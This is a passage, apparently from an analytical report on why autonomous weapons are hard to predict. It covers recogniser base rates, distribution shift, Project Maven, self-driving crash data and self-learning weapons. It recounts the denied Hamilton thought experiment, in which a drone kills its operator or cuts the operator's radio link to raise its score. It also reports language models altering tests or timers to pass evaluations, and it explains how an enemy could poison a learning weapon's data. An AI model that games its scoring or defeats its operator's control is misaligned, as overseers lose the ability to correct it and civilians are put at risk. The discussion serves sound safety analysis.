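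Now suppose a recogniser is just as accurate at telling fighters from civilians, and the user sends the drone over a town with 20 fighters and 5,000 civilians. The recogniser will accept about 18 fighters and 50 civilians, so only about a quarter of its matches are correct. The error rates are the same as before, and only the task is different. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that fighters have some visible feature for a recogniser to learn.

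### Freedom of means

A programmer can give a system both a destination and a route, or only the destination and let the software work out the route from sensor data. The ICRC associates the second approach with greater adaptability, which a robot needs in complicated surroundings. The second approach also makes the system's movements much harder to foresee. A drone that can choose among four headings once a minute has more than a billion billion possible paths in half an hour.

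A weapon's freedom of means can include its route, the order in which it attacks several targets, the direction it attacks from, and when it attacks. A drone that finds a tank in a village might strike immediately or follow the tank until it reaches open country. The software could choose either way to destroy the tank, but striking in the village would put the villagers at greater risk.

Some of this freedom is the reason for buying an autonomous system. Sifakis defines autonomy as the capacity to achieve goals by one's own means while adapting to changes in the environment. On his account, a thermostat is automated but not autonomous, because engineers can write out its fixed controller in full beforehand. The chess robot has no such controller and works out its plans during the game.

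It is sometimes possible to make a useful forecast about a system that chooses how to reach its goal. Sifakis describes a way to generate plans from a map of every state that the system and its surroundings can be in. The map includes both the system's own moves and changes in the environment that it cannot control. The method looks for a region of the map that has no forbidden states, that uncontrollable changes cannot push the system out of, and from which the system can still reach its goal. An engineer who finds such a region can promise that the system will avoid the forbidden states, without knowing which path it will take.

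Any guarantee about the weapon's behaviour is only as reliable as the engineers' model of its environment. They can't fully model a complex environment, and Sifakis notes that theory then cannot guarantee that a workable plan exists. The software instead plans a limited number of steps ahead, which he thinks may be enough for simple safety goals such as avoiding harmful states. Keeping a drone inside a permitted area is one such goal, because the drone can measure its own position. Limited planning would not be enough for a rule against striking when a child is behind a wall, because nothing on board can detect the child.

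### Military by nature and military by use

Even a perfect recogniser can only identify an object by its appearance, but whether the object is a lawful target depends on its role in the war. An object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars generally contribute by their nature. A hotel contributes by its use while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may contribute by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it.

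The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. Suppose the bus carries soldiers for the first hour of a weapon's six-hour search and ordinary passengers for the other five, and looks much the same throughout. If the weapon is equally likely to find the bus at any moment, the chance that the bus is still a military target when it is found is one in six. A tank will most likely be a military target for all six hours, so the user's judgement at launch is much more likely to hold when the weapon strikes.

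Purpose is even harder to identify, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do. The ICRC argues that the clues to these intentions are too varied and dependent on context to put into a standard profile.

Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that responds to the sound, shape and direction of travel of a particular enemy submarine, but a weapon designed to detect utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* says that limiting the types of target can reduce the number of unintended objects that fit the profile.

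These are good reasons to expect fewer surprises from a weapon that attacks only tanks than from one that attacks trucks. But the type of target only partly determines how predictable an attack is. A tank may be parked next to a school, or its crew may be climbing out with their hands up. A weapon that can attack only tanks is also not much use against an enemy who travels in pickup trucks. States disagree about whether to require such a restriction, as a later section explains.

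### Why people fit target profiles badly

Apart from mines, armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, according to the ICRC. People are harder to define as targets because the law protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and it protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Whether a person is protected therefore depends on what is happening around them and often on what they intend.

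The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to sell them for profit, the theft is not direct participation in hostilities, and nobody may attack the thief. If the thief is taking them to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation, and soldiers may attack the thief while it lasts. A camera could record the same images in both cases. Software that responds only to those images must treat the two thieves alike, so it will get one of them wrong, even with a better camera or more training.

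There is no single agreed way to surrender, and states do not even agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France, for example, treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, wave their arms in pain or crawl towards enemy lines to get medical help. A lawful target can become a protected person within seconds, long after the user launched the weapon.

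Human soldiers also misjudge these situations, which the ICRC accepts are difficult for people. Training a recogniser on raised hands and white flags might spare some people whom a cruder weapon would kill, but the user would still have little idea how often it would miss other ways of surrendering, because nobody can collect examples of them all. Article 36 goes further, arguing that no system can encode combatant status as a target profile. Both organisations want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the example of the thief is convincing whether or not one supports a ban.

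### When the objective is not what its author meant

A misspecified objective is a problem related to imperfect target profiles. It occurs when the score that a system learns to maximise is a poor measure of what its developers wanted, as with the imagined system that attacked fireworks to reduce the sound of gunfire.

The ICRC describes a simulation in which researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. The robot learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, which was a perfect result by that measure because its feet never touched the ground.

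The best-known military example is a simulated test that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The Society's summary, which Willison (2023) copied onto his blog, described a test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. In the story, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. PolitiFact recounts that the trainers in the story then taught the system not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

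The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reports that an air force spokesperson denied the service had run any such simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice on 2 June saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes Hamilton as saying that the air force had never run the experiment.

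The story is still useful as a thought experiment. Suppose that the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, that there are ten sites, and that the operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys gets 70 points, and one that kills the operator and destroys every site gets 100. The trainers can correct the scoring, but each correction deals only with a trick that someone has thought of. If they subtract 1,000 points for killing the operator, the drone can still get 100 by attacking the tower to cut the radio link. If they instead award points only for strikes that the operator has approved, attacking the tower gains nothing, but the drone could raise its score by keeping houses near a missile site out of the camera's view, so that the operator approves more strikes.

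The story makes three strong assumptions: the score counts forbidden strikes, the drone is physically able to carry them out, and training gives it a chance to discover that attacking the operator raises its score. Engineers can remove the second by building a lock that releases no weapon without an approval code and keeping that lock outside the software that learns. Sifakis distinguishes critical goals, which the system must never violate, from best-effort goals, which it pursues as well as it can. In Hamilton's story the trainers treated the operator's permission as a matter of points when it should have been a critical goal.

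There is better evidence that systems exploit their scoring. In 2025 and 2026 evaluators recorded many such cases among language models, mostly on automatically marked programming tasks. When asked to make a program pass a set of tests, some models changed the tests or wrote code that simply returned the expected answers. Others, asked to make a program run faster, interfered with the timer. The frequency varied widely between models and tasks. These results do not measure how often a weapon would do something similar, but they show that the problem did not disappear as systems became more capable.

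A faulty training score makes a weapon's behaviour harder for its user to forecast than an imperfect target profile does. A weapon with a fixed profile attacks the wrong thing when something other than the intended target happens to fit the profile, so the user can try to estimate how often that will happen. But a system trained against a faulty score may have learned to seek out the situations in which the score is wrong.

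### How far a narrow task restores predictability

If broad tasks make a weapon less predictable, one response is to keep the software complex but give it very little to do. Some support for this comes from the ICRC, which is generally wary of machine learning in weapons. It thought in 2019 that a system trained by trial and error might carry out its task in unexpected ways but would not suddenly take up a completely different one. This is less reassuring for a general-purpose language model, which has no single task.

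Engineers can also narrow the task by design, using written rules to limit a trained model, as in the drone that cannot attack outside a set area. One way is to require the rule and the model to agree before the weapon fires:

Attack(x) = R(x) and M(x)

Here x is the set of sensor readings, R is the rule and M is the model. Suppose the ship's gun from the previous section keeps its rule about speed and course, and a model then tries to reject decoys. If the speed measurement is right, the crew knows the gun will not fire at a fishing boat, whatever the model does. If the designers replaced "and" with "or", the model could add targets that the rule excludes, and the crew would lose this assurance.

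The method works when a simple measurement rules out nearly everything the user wants to protect, as high speed does at sea. No such measurement separates fighters from the civilians around them. A rule that accepts only human shapes still accepts everyone in the town, so the model has to tell fighters from civilians. Narrowing the task in words doesn't help either. Hamilton's imaginary drone had the task of destroying only missile sites, but it also had plenty of freedom in how to pursue that task.

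Even a task that is narrow in every respect, like a landmine's, can have effects that nobody foresees. The ICRC finds the same thing in factories, where industrial robots repeat their movements very predictably but become dangerous when people get too close. Factories therefore put the robot behind a barrier and stop it automatically if anyone enters. Armed forces sometimes fence off the area around an autonomous weapon for the same reason, but they can't fence off a town they are fighting over.

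## The complexity of the environment

Armed forces have much less control over their machines' surroundings than factory owners do. These surroundings affect which situations a weapon encounters, how well its sensors and software work there, and who is near the target when the weapon explodes.

People call an environment "complex" for several different reasons. It may contain many kinds of object, change quickly, or be hard for sensors to observe. It may also be full of civilians, or unlike the places where developers tested the weapon. The same environment can be easy in one of these respects and very hard in another.

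### What makes surroundings difficult

The variety of objects matters because any of them might produce readings that fit the target profile. A user could list every object that might do so on an empty plain, but not in a city, where buses, cranes and bin lorries also partly hide one another. Popular Science describes a presentation in October 2020 at which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. The video in the same demonstration marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. The claim about vehicles may well have been true, but a car park also contains things other than vehicles.

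The faster an environment changes, the sooner the user's knowledge of it becomes outdated. A crowd at a bus stop can form and disperse in minutes. Even slow changes can mislead the user if nobody updates the records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings said that the US command had used outdated intelligence. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, but a user could also set an autonomous weapon's search area from an old map.

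Sensing gets worse in rain, fog, smoke and darkness, and jamming can drown out radio signals. Each sensor has its own weaknesses. According to the University of York's *Handling change during operation*, lidar, which measures distances with laser light, is fast and produces very detailed images, but is sensitive to rain and fog and can't detect anything behind the first surface it meets. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* cites Holland Michel's warning that in a particular light, even a speck of dust on a sensor might lead an algorithm to classify a civilian object as a military one.

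When civilians are present, there are more people and objects that a weapon might mistake for targets, and each mistake has worse consequences. Civilians can be at risk even when the software makes no mistakes, as in the example of the radar beside occupied houses.

How far an environment is from test conditions depends on both the place itself and where the developers collected their data. Holland Michel (2021) writes in *Known Unknowns*, the UNIDIR study of data problems, that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used. A hedge that hides half a lorry makes the data incomplete, and a fogged lens makes them inaccurate. A sharp picture of the whole lorry can still be misaligned with the developers' data if they never photographed that kind of lorry.

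### Open sea, desert and city

The table gives a rough comparison of three settings, and there are exceptions to every entry.

| | Open sea | Desert | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of objects | Low | Low | Very high |
| Speed of change | Usually slow | Usually slow | Fast, with traffic and crowds |
| Sensing | Long views, but spray and glare | Long views, but dust and heat haze | Walls block most views |
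| Civilians | Few, mostly on ships | Few, near roads and settlements | Many, often indoors |
| Resemblance to test data | Depends on the ships photographed | High if developers trained there | Varies from one city to another |

A 2015 UNIDIR paper on weapons at sea cites experts who suggested that fully autonomous weapons would probably appear first in the relatively "uncluttered" maritime environment. The example of ship defence guns supports this view, since a fast object heading for a warship far from land is seldom harmless. However, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on US military AI, told The Wire China that one drop of spray can disrupt tracking on a vessel with a single camera.

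A boat with several lenses is less vulnerable. If spray blocks each of three lenses 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be blocked only 0.1 per cent of the time. But a wave that soaks the whole boat blocks all three at once, so the true figure will be higher.

Users can sometimes restrict a weapon's search to places and times that are easier to predict. The ocean is less cluttered than a harbour, and a city street has fewer people in it at four in the morning than at noon. These restrictions can exclude some of the situations that would be hardest to foresee, but they usually also cause the weapon to miss some targets.

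### The same recogniser in different places

Even if every picture is clear, the mixture of objects in a place affects how far a user can trust a recogniser. The earlier example of a town with 20 fighters and 5,000 civilians was a case of a general rule. Suppose a recogniser flags 95 per cent of the tanks it sees and 1 per cent of all other vehicles. If p is the proportion of vehicles that are tanks, then:

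Share of flags that are right = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

The top line counts the tanks that the recogniser flags, and the bottom line adds the other vehicles that it flags by mistake.

| Proportion of vehicles that are tanks | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

For the last figure, suppose there are 100,000 vehicles on the roads around a city, 100 of them tanks. The recogniser flags 95 of the tanks. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other vehicles, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags are right. Every row describes the same recogniser in different surroundings.

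The usual measure of accuracy does not show this problem. In a test with equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, the recogniser classifies 97 per cent of them correctly. Around the city it classifies 99 per cent correctly, because nearly everything there is an ordinary vehicle and it rarely flags one as a tank. Yet more than nine in ten of its flags there are wrong. For 90 per cent of them to be right, the recogniser could flag only about one ordinary vehicle in 9,500.

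A user who knows the error rates and the proportion of tanks can foresee all this, but in war users often have to guess the proportion. A user who believes one vehicle in ten is a tank will expect 91 per cent of the flags to be right, but far fewer will be right if the true proportion is one in a thousand.

### How distribution shift lowers accuracy

The calculation assumed that the recogniser makes errors at the same rate everywhere. In practice, its error rates often change too, because the data it receives in use differs from the data its developers used. This difference is called distribution shift.

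The problem starts in training, when the model learns to rely on whatever distinguishes the labels in the developers' images. If the developers photographed every tank on sand and every lorry on tarmac, the colour of the ground distinguishes them as well as the shape of the vehicle does. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a model that relies on ground colour can score very well.

Suppose the model then classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures from the same collection correctly. By standard statistics, its true accuracy on such pictures is very probably between about 88 and 92 per cent. But if the test pictures, like the training pictures, show tanks on sand and lorries on tarmac, the test cannot show that the model relies on the ground to tell them apart. A larger test of the same kind would estimate accuracy on such pictures more precisely, but it still would not measure accuracy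 when the vehicles are on other ground.

In use, the weapon meets a different mixture of conditions. Its accuracy there is a weighted average:

Accuracy in use = Σ (share of pictures in each condition × accuracy in that condition)

The next table uses invented figures for a recogniser whose developers tested it mostly in good weather.

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of test pictures | Share of pictures in use |
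|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 95% | 80% | 20% |
| Dusk | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Fog | 40% | 5% | 60% |

The average accuracy in the test is 90 per cent, but the average in a foggy valley is 59 per cent. A user with the whole table and a weather forecast could predict this drop, but a user with only the 90 per cent figure could not. Even the whole table is of little help in snow, because it has no row for those conditions.

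### Why stated confidence can stay high

Recognisers often fail to give low confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions. Softmax divides 100 per cent among the labels on the model's list even if none fits, as in the combine harvester example. Confidence can even rise as objects become less like those in the training data.

Take a very simple recogniser with two labels, lorry and missile launcher, and one measurement, x, which is how many times longer than it is wide an object appears. In the training pictures, which an aircraft took from the side at a slant, lorries have values between 2 and 3 and launchers have values between 5 and 6. Training puts the dividing line at 4. With only two labels, softmax reduces to a formula such as this one:

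Confidence in "launcher" = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − 4)))

A typical launcher, 5.5 times as long as it is wide, gets a confidence of 95 per cent. When the aircraft flies directly overhead, a lorry with a long trailer appears 7.5 times as long as it is wide, and the recogniser labels it a launcher with 99.9 per cent confidence. The formula calculates confidence from an object's distance from the dividing line and does not account for whether the developers trained the model on anything similar. Real recognisers use far more measurements but can fail in the same way.

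*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes a similar mismatch in a US Air Force trial. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior air force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence was 90 per cent.

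The 90 per cent figure was the program's own estimate, although some later accounts treat it as the accuracy the air force had expected. Simpson did not say how many images the trial used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change lowered the accuracy. Still, the 65-point gap is far too large to be explained by rounding in his figures.

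Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. In the same report, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, explained that such brittleness occurs when developers have too many images from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Carmakers can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph an enemy's missiles from every side. Developers therefore often add artificial images made from real ones. These can supply missing angles, but they include only the variations someone has thought to add.

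Engineers can also add software that blocks an attack if the picture does not resemble the training data. This check would probably catch a view from an unfamiliar angle, but it is less likely to catch an unfamiliar object that looks ordinary by the measurements the check uses.

### Project Maven, from desert to snow

Project Maven provides the longest public record of recognisers being moved from one environment to another. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, which helps US forces find and choose targets. People review what the system detects, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but its recognisers do the same job as a recogniser in a weapon's guidance system.

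The early results were poor even in the places the team had built the system for. Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

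The models then improved in dry country but failed elsewhere. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, gives a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines was 30 per cent or lower, and that the objects were different as well as the background.

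In Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models had trouble with snow, and their detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. They could not reliably recognise tanks or pick out those that had lost their turrets, so analysts could not use the models to assess battle damage. The Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, its contractors retrained the models, and the scores began to recover. By May, according to Kraus, a US Army corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and it shared 267 on its busiest day. That number is evidence that people found the system useful, but it does not measure how often the system was right.

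In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven's later performance, which Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, but their accuracy would presumably fall too.

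These percentages are not directly comparable, because they may measure different things. Kraus's figure for Somalia is about how many detections were wrong, while a detection score may instead measure how many of the real objects a model found. A weapon that finds only 30 per cent of the tanks will waste a lot of flights, but one that is right in only 30 per cent of its attacks will hit something else in the other 70 per cent. Manson's interview does not explain how the Maven team measured its scores, or on how many images. Still, reports from several places describe a large drop in performance after a change of surroundings, as one would expect from distribution shift.

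More recent accounts describe progress in particular settings. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But The Wire China quotes Manson as saying that accuracy at sea is "not where anyone would want it to be". Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told reporters in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. A later section covers camouflage and other forms of deception.

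This evidence comes from a journalist and a manufacturer, not from controlled trials. It suggests that developers can now adapt a recogniser to a new place if they have the time and the pictures, but not that it will work there without that effort. Retraining also changes the model, so users need new test results before they can rely on it. In the first days of a war, they may lack both the pictures and the test results.

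### What self-driving cars can and cannot show

Armed forces seldom publish their failures, but US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) uses those reports to look for kinds of failure that weapons might share. She sorts the 2023 crashes in California into four categories.

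| Category | Share of crashes | Did developers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection of an obstacle | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

The two categories that developers had not anticipated account for 83 per cent of the crashes. Developers discovered them only when the cars drove on real roads. This is good evidence that a system's most common failures can remain unknown through years of development, even in an industry with a lot of money and a strong interest in finding them.

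In the largest category, Cummings infers a false detection when a car brakes hard for no visible reason and the vehicle behind hits it, and she calls these detections "possible". About 30 per cent of crashes between human drivers are also collisions from behind, so false obstacles may not explain the whole 50 per cent. The percentages are shares of crashes, so they do not measure how often the cars crashed.

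An accident in San Francisco in late 2023 shows how an unforeseen combination of events can make a system fail. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked but still hit her, and she fell underneath it. It had no sensor that could detect her there, so it pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. A test of emergency braking might not have covered what the car should do after hitting someone.

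War is a harder environment than traffic in most relevant ways. Streets have lane markings and rules, companies can drive the same streets for years, and according to Cummings every company relies on people who can help the cars remotely. As Law in Action points out, pedestrians have no reason to fool a car, while soldiers work hard to blend into foliage. But a weapon can often avoid harming civilians by not attacking, whereas a car has no such safe default, since stopping suddenly may cause a crash. The crash figures therefore can't show how often a weapon would fail, but they are a reason to expect that its designers will not have thought of every important failure.

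Cummings concludes that countries should build physical test ranges for military AI, because simulation alone may never expose hidden faults. In the presentation *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, Reid, a scientist at Australia's defence research agency, says that designers of simulations aim for realistic detail but exclude the unexpected. He thinks they should give up some of the detail to include more surprises. The two proposals fit together reasonably well, since a test range also contains only what someone has put there and can leave out the unexpected too.

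### Whether complexity is the right word

Although a more complex environment seems less predictable, Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*, dispute that complexity is the main obstacle to prediction. They write about computer simulations of societies, not weapons, but their argument applies to any attempt to forecast what many interacting things will do.

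Their first thought experiment uses the cellular automata that Toole and Page studied, which are rows of cells that change according to a simple rule. In it, someone has run an automaton and forgotten its rule but kept two successive snapshots of its cells. There are only 256 rules, so the person can try them all and discard every rule that does not turn the first snapshot into the second. If only one rule remains, the person can use it to predict the later states exactly, provided that the snapshots cover enough of the row.

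Polhill and colleagues tried this with rule 110, which is among the most complex of the 256. When the second snapshot contained about 20 cells, only the true rule remained in most runs. In one run four candidate rules remained, but all four still predicted the same states for some cells several steps later. Toole and Page's predictor had done little better than chance on most rules of this kind only because it had less information and did less calculation.

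The family of automata that includes the Game of Life has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible rules, far too many to try. Even a forecaster who knows the rule would have to consider about 4 × 10⁶⁵ update sequences to cover ten cells over ten steps if the cells update one at a time in an unknown order. Polhill and colleagues accept that such searches are impossible in practice and claim only that they are possible in principle, which does not help a commander who has an hour to decide.

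Their account of partial prediction is more useful to a commander. Even if several candidate rules remain, a forecaster can exclude any outcome that none of them produces. Similarly, the user of a weapon may not know which vehicle it will strike, but may know that it will strike nothing beyond a river because a written rule keeps it on the near side. That knowledge is much more useful if there is a refugee camp across the river than if there is only an empty field.

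Polhill and colleagues regard what they call wickedness as the greater obstacle. A wicked system has many kinds of participant, and its own activity changes both the participants and the rules they follow. New kinds of thing appear that no one's model included, so forecasts are futile beyond the very short term. War fits this description well. For example, fighting produced the tanks without turrets that Maven's recognisers failed to identify correctly.

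More data only partly solves this problem. Reid argues that additional data adds information about a system only under very restrictive conditions, including that the process producing the data does not change. Another 10,000 pictures of the Afghan desert might have made Maven more accurate in Afghanistan, but would have improved its accuracy little in the jungle.

"Complexity" is therefore too broad a term when applied to weapons, although a complex environment can cause errors. The tank calculation involved nothing new, yet there were enough ordinary vehicles to make most flags wrong. But a busy shipping lane whose traffic the developers have studied for years may be easier to forecast than a snowfield they have never photographed. A snowfield looks like one of the simplest landscapes, but Maven's recognisers failed in the snow because they had been trained in the desert and the jungle.

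## Learning during use

Maven's image recognisers got better at handling snow in Ukraine because people collected new pictures and retrained them. A weapon that could retrain itself might cope better when its surroundings change. But its user would have to predict what it will have learned by the time it attacks, as well as what it will encounter.

### Four arrangements that people call learning

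| Arrangement | What changes after release | Who changes it | Self-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| Frozen model with a memory | Stored information about the current mission | The system | No, if the memory is wiped after each mission |
| Model retrained between missions | The model | People | No |
| Model that updates itself | The model | The system | Yes |

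A frozen model has finished learning before it enters service. The ICRC found in 2019 that most civilian applications worked this way, because systems that train while in use make more errors. The drone software in Ukraine generally seems to be frozen too. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that it compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot says that his guidance system has a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and so on, by which he means things the system was trained on before the flight.

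The same drones also have a memory in the ordinary sense, because they store an image of the target that the pilot marked. On the next flight the stored image is different, so the drone flies at something else, although nobody has changed the model. Language models do something similar when earlier messages affect their later answers. In symbols:

action = f(readings, memory; θ)

The model's internal numbers, θ, stay the same. Testers can treat the memory as another input and try different contents, but there may be a great many. Ten stored yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 different memories for every set of readings. If the memory carries over from one mission to the next, the weapon's behaviour depends on a history that no tester has seen, so the weapon is self-learning for practical purposes even though θ is unchanged.

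In online learning, a model updates its parameters θ in the field, before anyone has tested the new version. When people retrain a model between missions, they can test it before it is used. The ICRC warns that online learning adds a further layer of unpredictability, and cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public and was soon expressing extremist views.

### Why an update makes old test results unreliable

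A common way to update a model is to change its internal numbers a little after each new example:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (slope of the error)

The slope shows which way to change each number to reduce the error on that example, and η sets the size of the step. Because the model uses the same numbers for many different pictures, an update that corrects its answer on a muddy truck can also unintentionally change its answer on a tractor.

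The test results describe the model with the old θ, but the weapon no longer runs that model after the update. Wallach adds that learning can change both the information and the algorithm that processes it.

The old test results still limit how much worse an updated recogniser can do on the same test. Suppose the old version was right on 97 per cent of the test pictures, and the new version gives a different answer on 1 per cent of them. Even if all the changed answers were right before and are wrong now, the new version is right on 96 per cent. But if school buses make up 1 per cent of the pictures, it could get every school bus wrong and still score 96 per cent. The guaranteed minimum also falls with each update, reaching 47 per cent after 50 updates that each change 1 per cent of the answers.

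Engineers who retrain a model can compare the new version with the old one, look at the images for which their outputs differ, and reject the new version. If a weapon updates itself during a mission, nobody can make that comparison before the next attack.

### Learning the wrong lesson

The Future of Life Institute published a fictional scenario in which an autonomous weapon serves in the Caucasus, where snipers often use houses with certain features. Its owners later send it to Sana'a, Yemen. There it mistakes a similar house for a sniper's nest, fires a rocket-propelled grenade and kills ten civilians. The lieutenant in charge had given the same order to other copies of the weapon without incident.

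A very simple learning rule can produce this mistake. Suppose the weapon keeps a running estimate of the chance that such a house hides a sniper, and treats the house as a nest whenever the estimate is above 50 per cent. In the first city, 80 of 100 such houses hid snipers, so the estimate is 80 per cent. In the second city, none of them does. One version of the weapon averages over every house it has ever seen. Another gives more weight to recent houses:

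new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest result

The latest result is 1 for a sniper and 0 for an empty house.

| | Average of all houses | More weight on recent houses |
|---|---|---|
| Empty houses it misjudges before it stops | 60 | 5 |
| Estimate after 100 empty houses | 40% | Almost 0% |
| Sniper houses in a row that make it start again | 41 | 7 |

The averaging version is slow to unlearn what was true in the first city. The other version adapts after five mistakes, but if its owners send it back to the first city, it will at first miss snipers that it used to find. Neural networks can lose skills in a similar way because training on new examples overwrites numbers that the old skill relied on. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces the problem, but the weapon must then carry those examples.

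The last row of the table shows how an enemy could poison the data without breaking into the weapon's software. Snipers could fire from seven such houses in a row and then leave, and the faster learner would treat the next family's house as a sniper's nest. Poisoned data can also reach a model that people retrain, but they have a chance to check the data and the finished model before it is used.

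A weapon often cannot find out whether it was right, although the example so far has assumed that it can. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so its software cannot learn from the result unless the munition has sent data back. A drone that survives may record only a ruined house, which doesn't show whether a sniper was inside. If its software counts every house it destroys as a sniper's nest, each mistake will make similar mistakes more likely. The software also learns nothing about the houses it did not attack.

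### Copies that become different weapons

Self-learning weapons of the same model come to behave differently as their experiences differ, and a difference in the order of events can be enough. Suppose two copies use the faster rule, start with an estimate of 50 per cent and visit the same ten houses, five with snipers and five without. The copy that meets all the snipers first ends with an estimate of about 42 per cent, while the copy that meets them last ends at about 58 per cent. Only the second copy will treat the next such house as a nest.

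Besides training on the model, the user of a self-learning weapon must know what the particular machine has learned, which the Future of Life Institute calls "unit familiarity". A soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other M777, but a commander with 50 copies of a self-learning weapon would need to know what each one had learned. This would be hard because a weapon may collect huge amounts of data in combat, and nobody can easily tell which parts will matter next time.

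An army could keep copies of a weapon alike by sending every update to all of them. But if one copy learned something wrong, the update would give every copy the same fault, a problem the next section discusses.

### The X-62A: learned software revised between flights

The most detailed public example of learned software in a combat aircraft is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for tests in California. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers first loaded software from the Air Combat Evolution programme into the jet in early December 2022. AFRL, the air force's research laboratory, also had software from a second programme on the jet that month, and counted 12 test flights across the two programmes. The opponents were simulated. An official from the laboratory's programme said the team could fly its software,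 update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

In 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, and came within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight. The line count doesn't measure how often anyone retrained the software, because retraining changes the numbers in a model and can happen independently of changes to the code.

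According to accounts that describe the X-62A as a machine that learns to fight, people revised its software between flights. Nothing in them indicates that it changed itself in the air, so it belongs with models that people retrain. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. That is a good sign for the method, although 21 flights are too few to reveal rare failures, and each revision meant that the earlier flights had tested somewhat different software.

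AFRL's official credited the fast pace of revision to the aircraft's safety trip system. Limits of this kind are useful because they can stay fixed while the learned software changes. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one based on control barrier functions, which are mathematical rules that keep a system inside a safe region. In its simplest form, such a rule might be:

speed towards the limit ≤ k × distance from the limit

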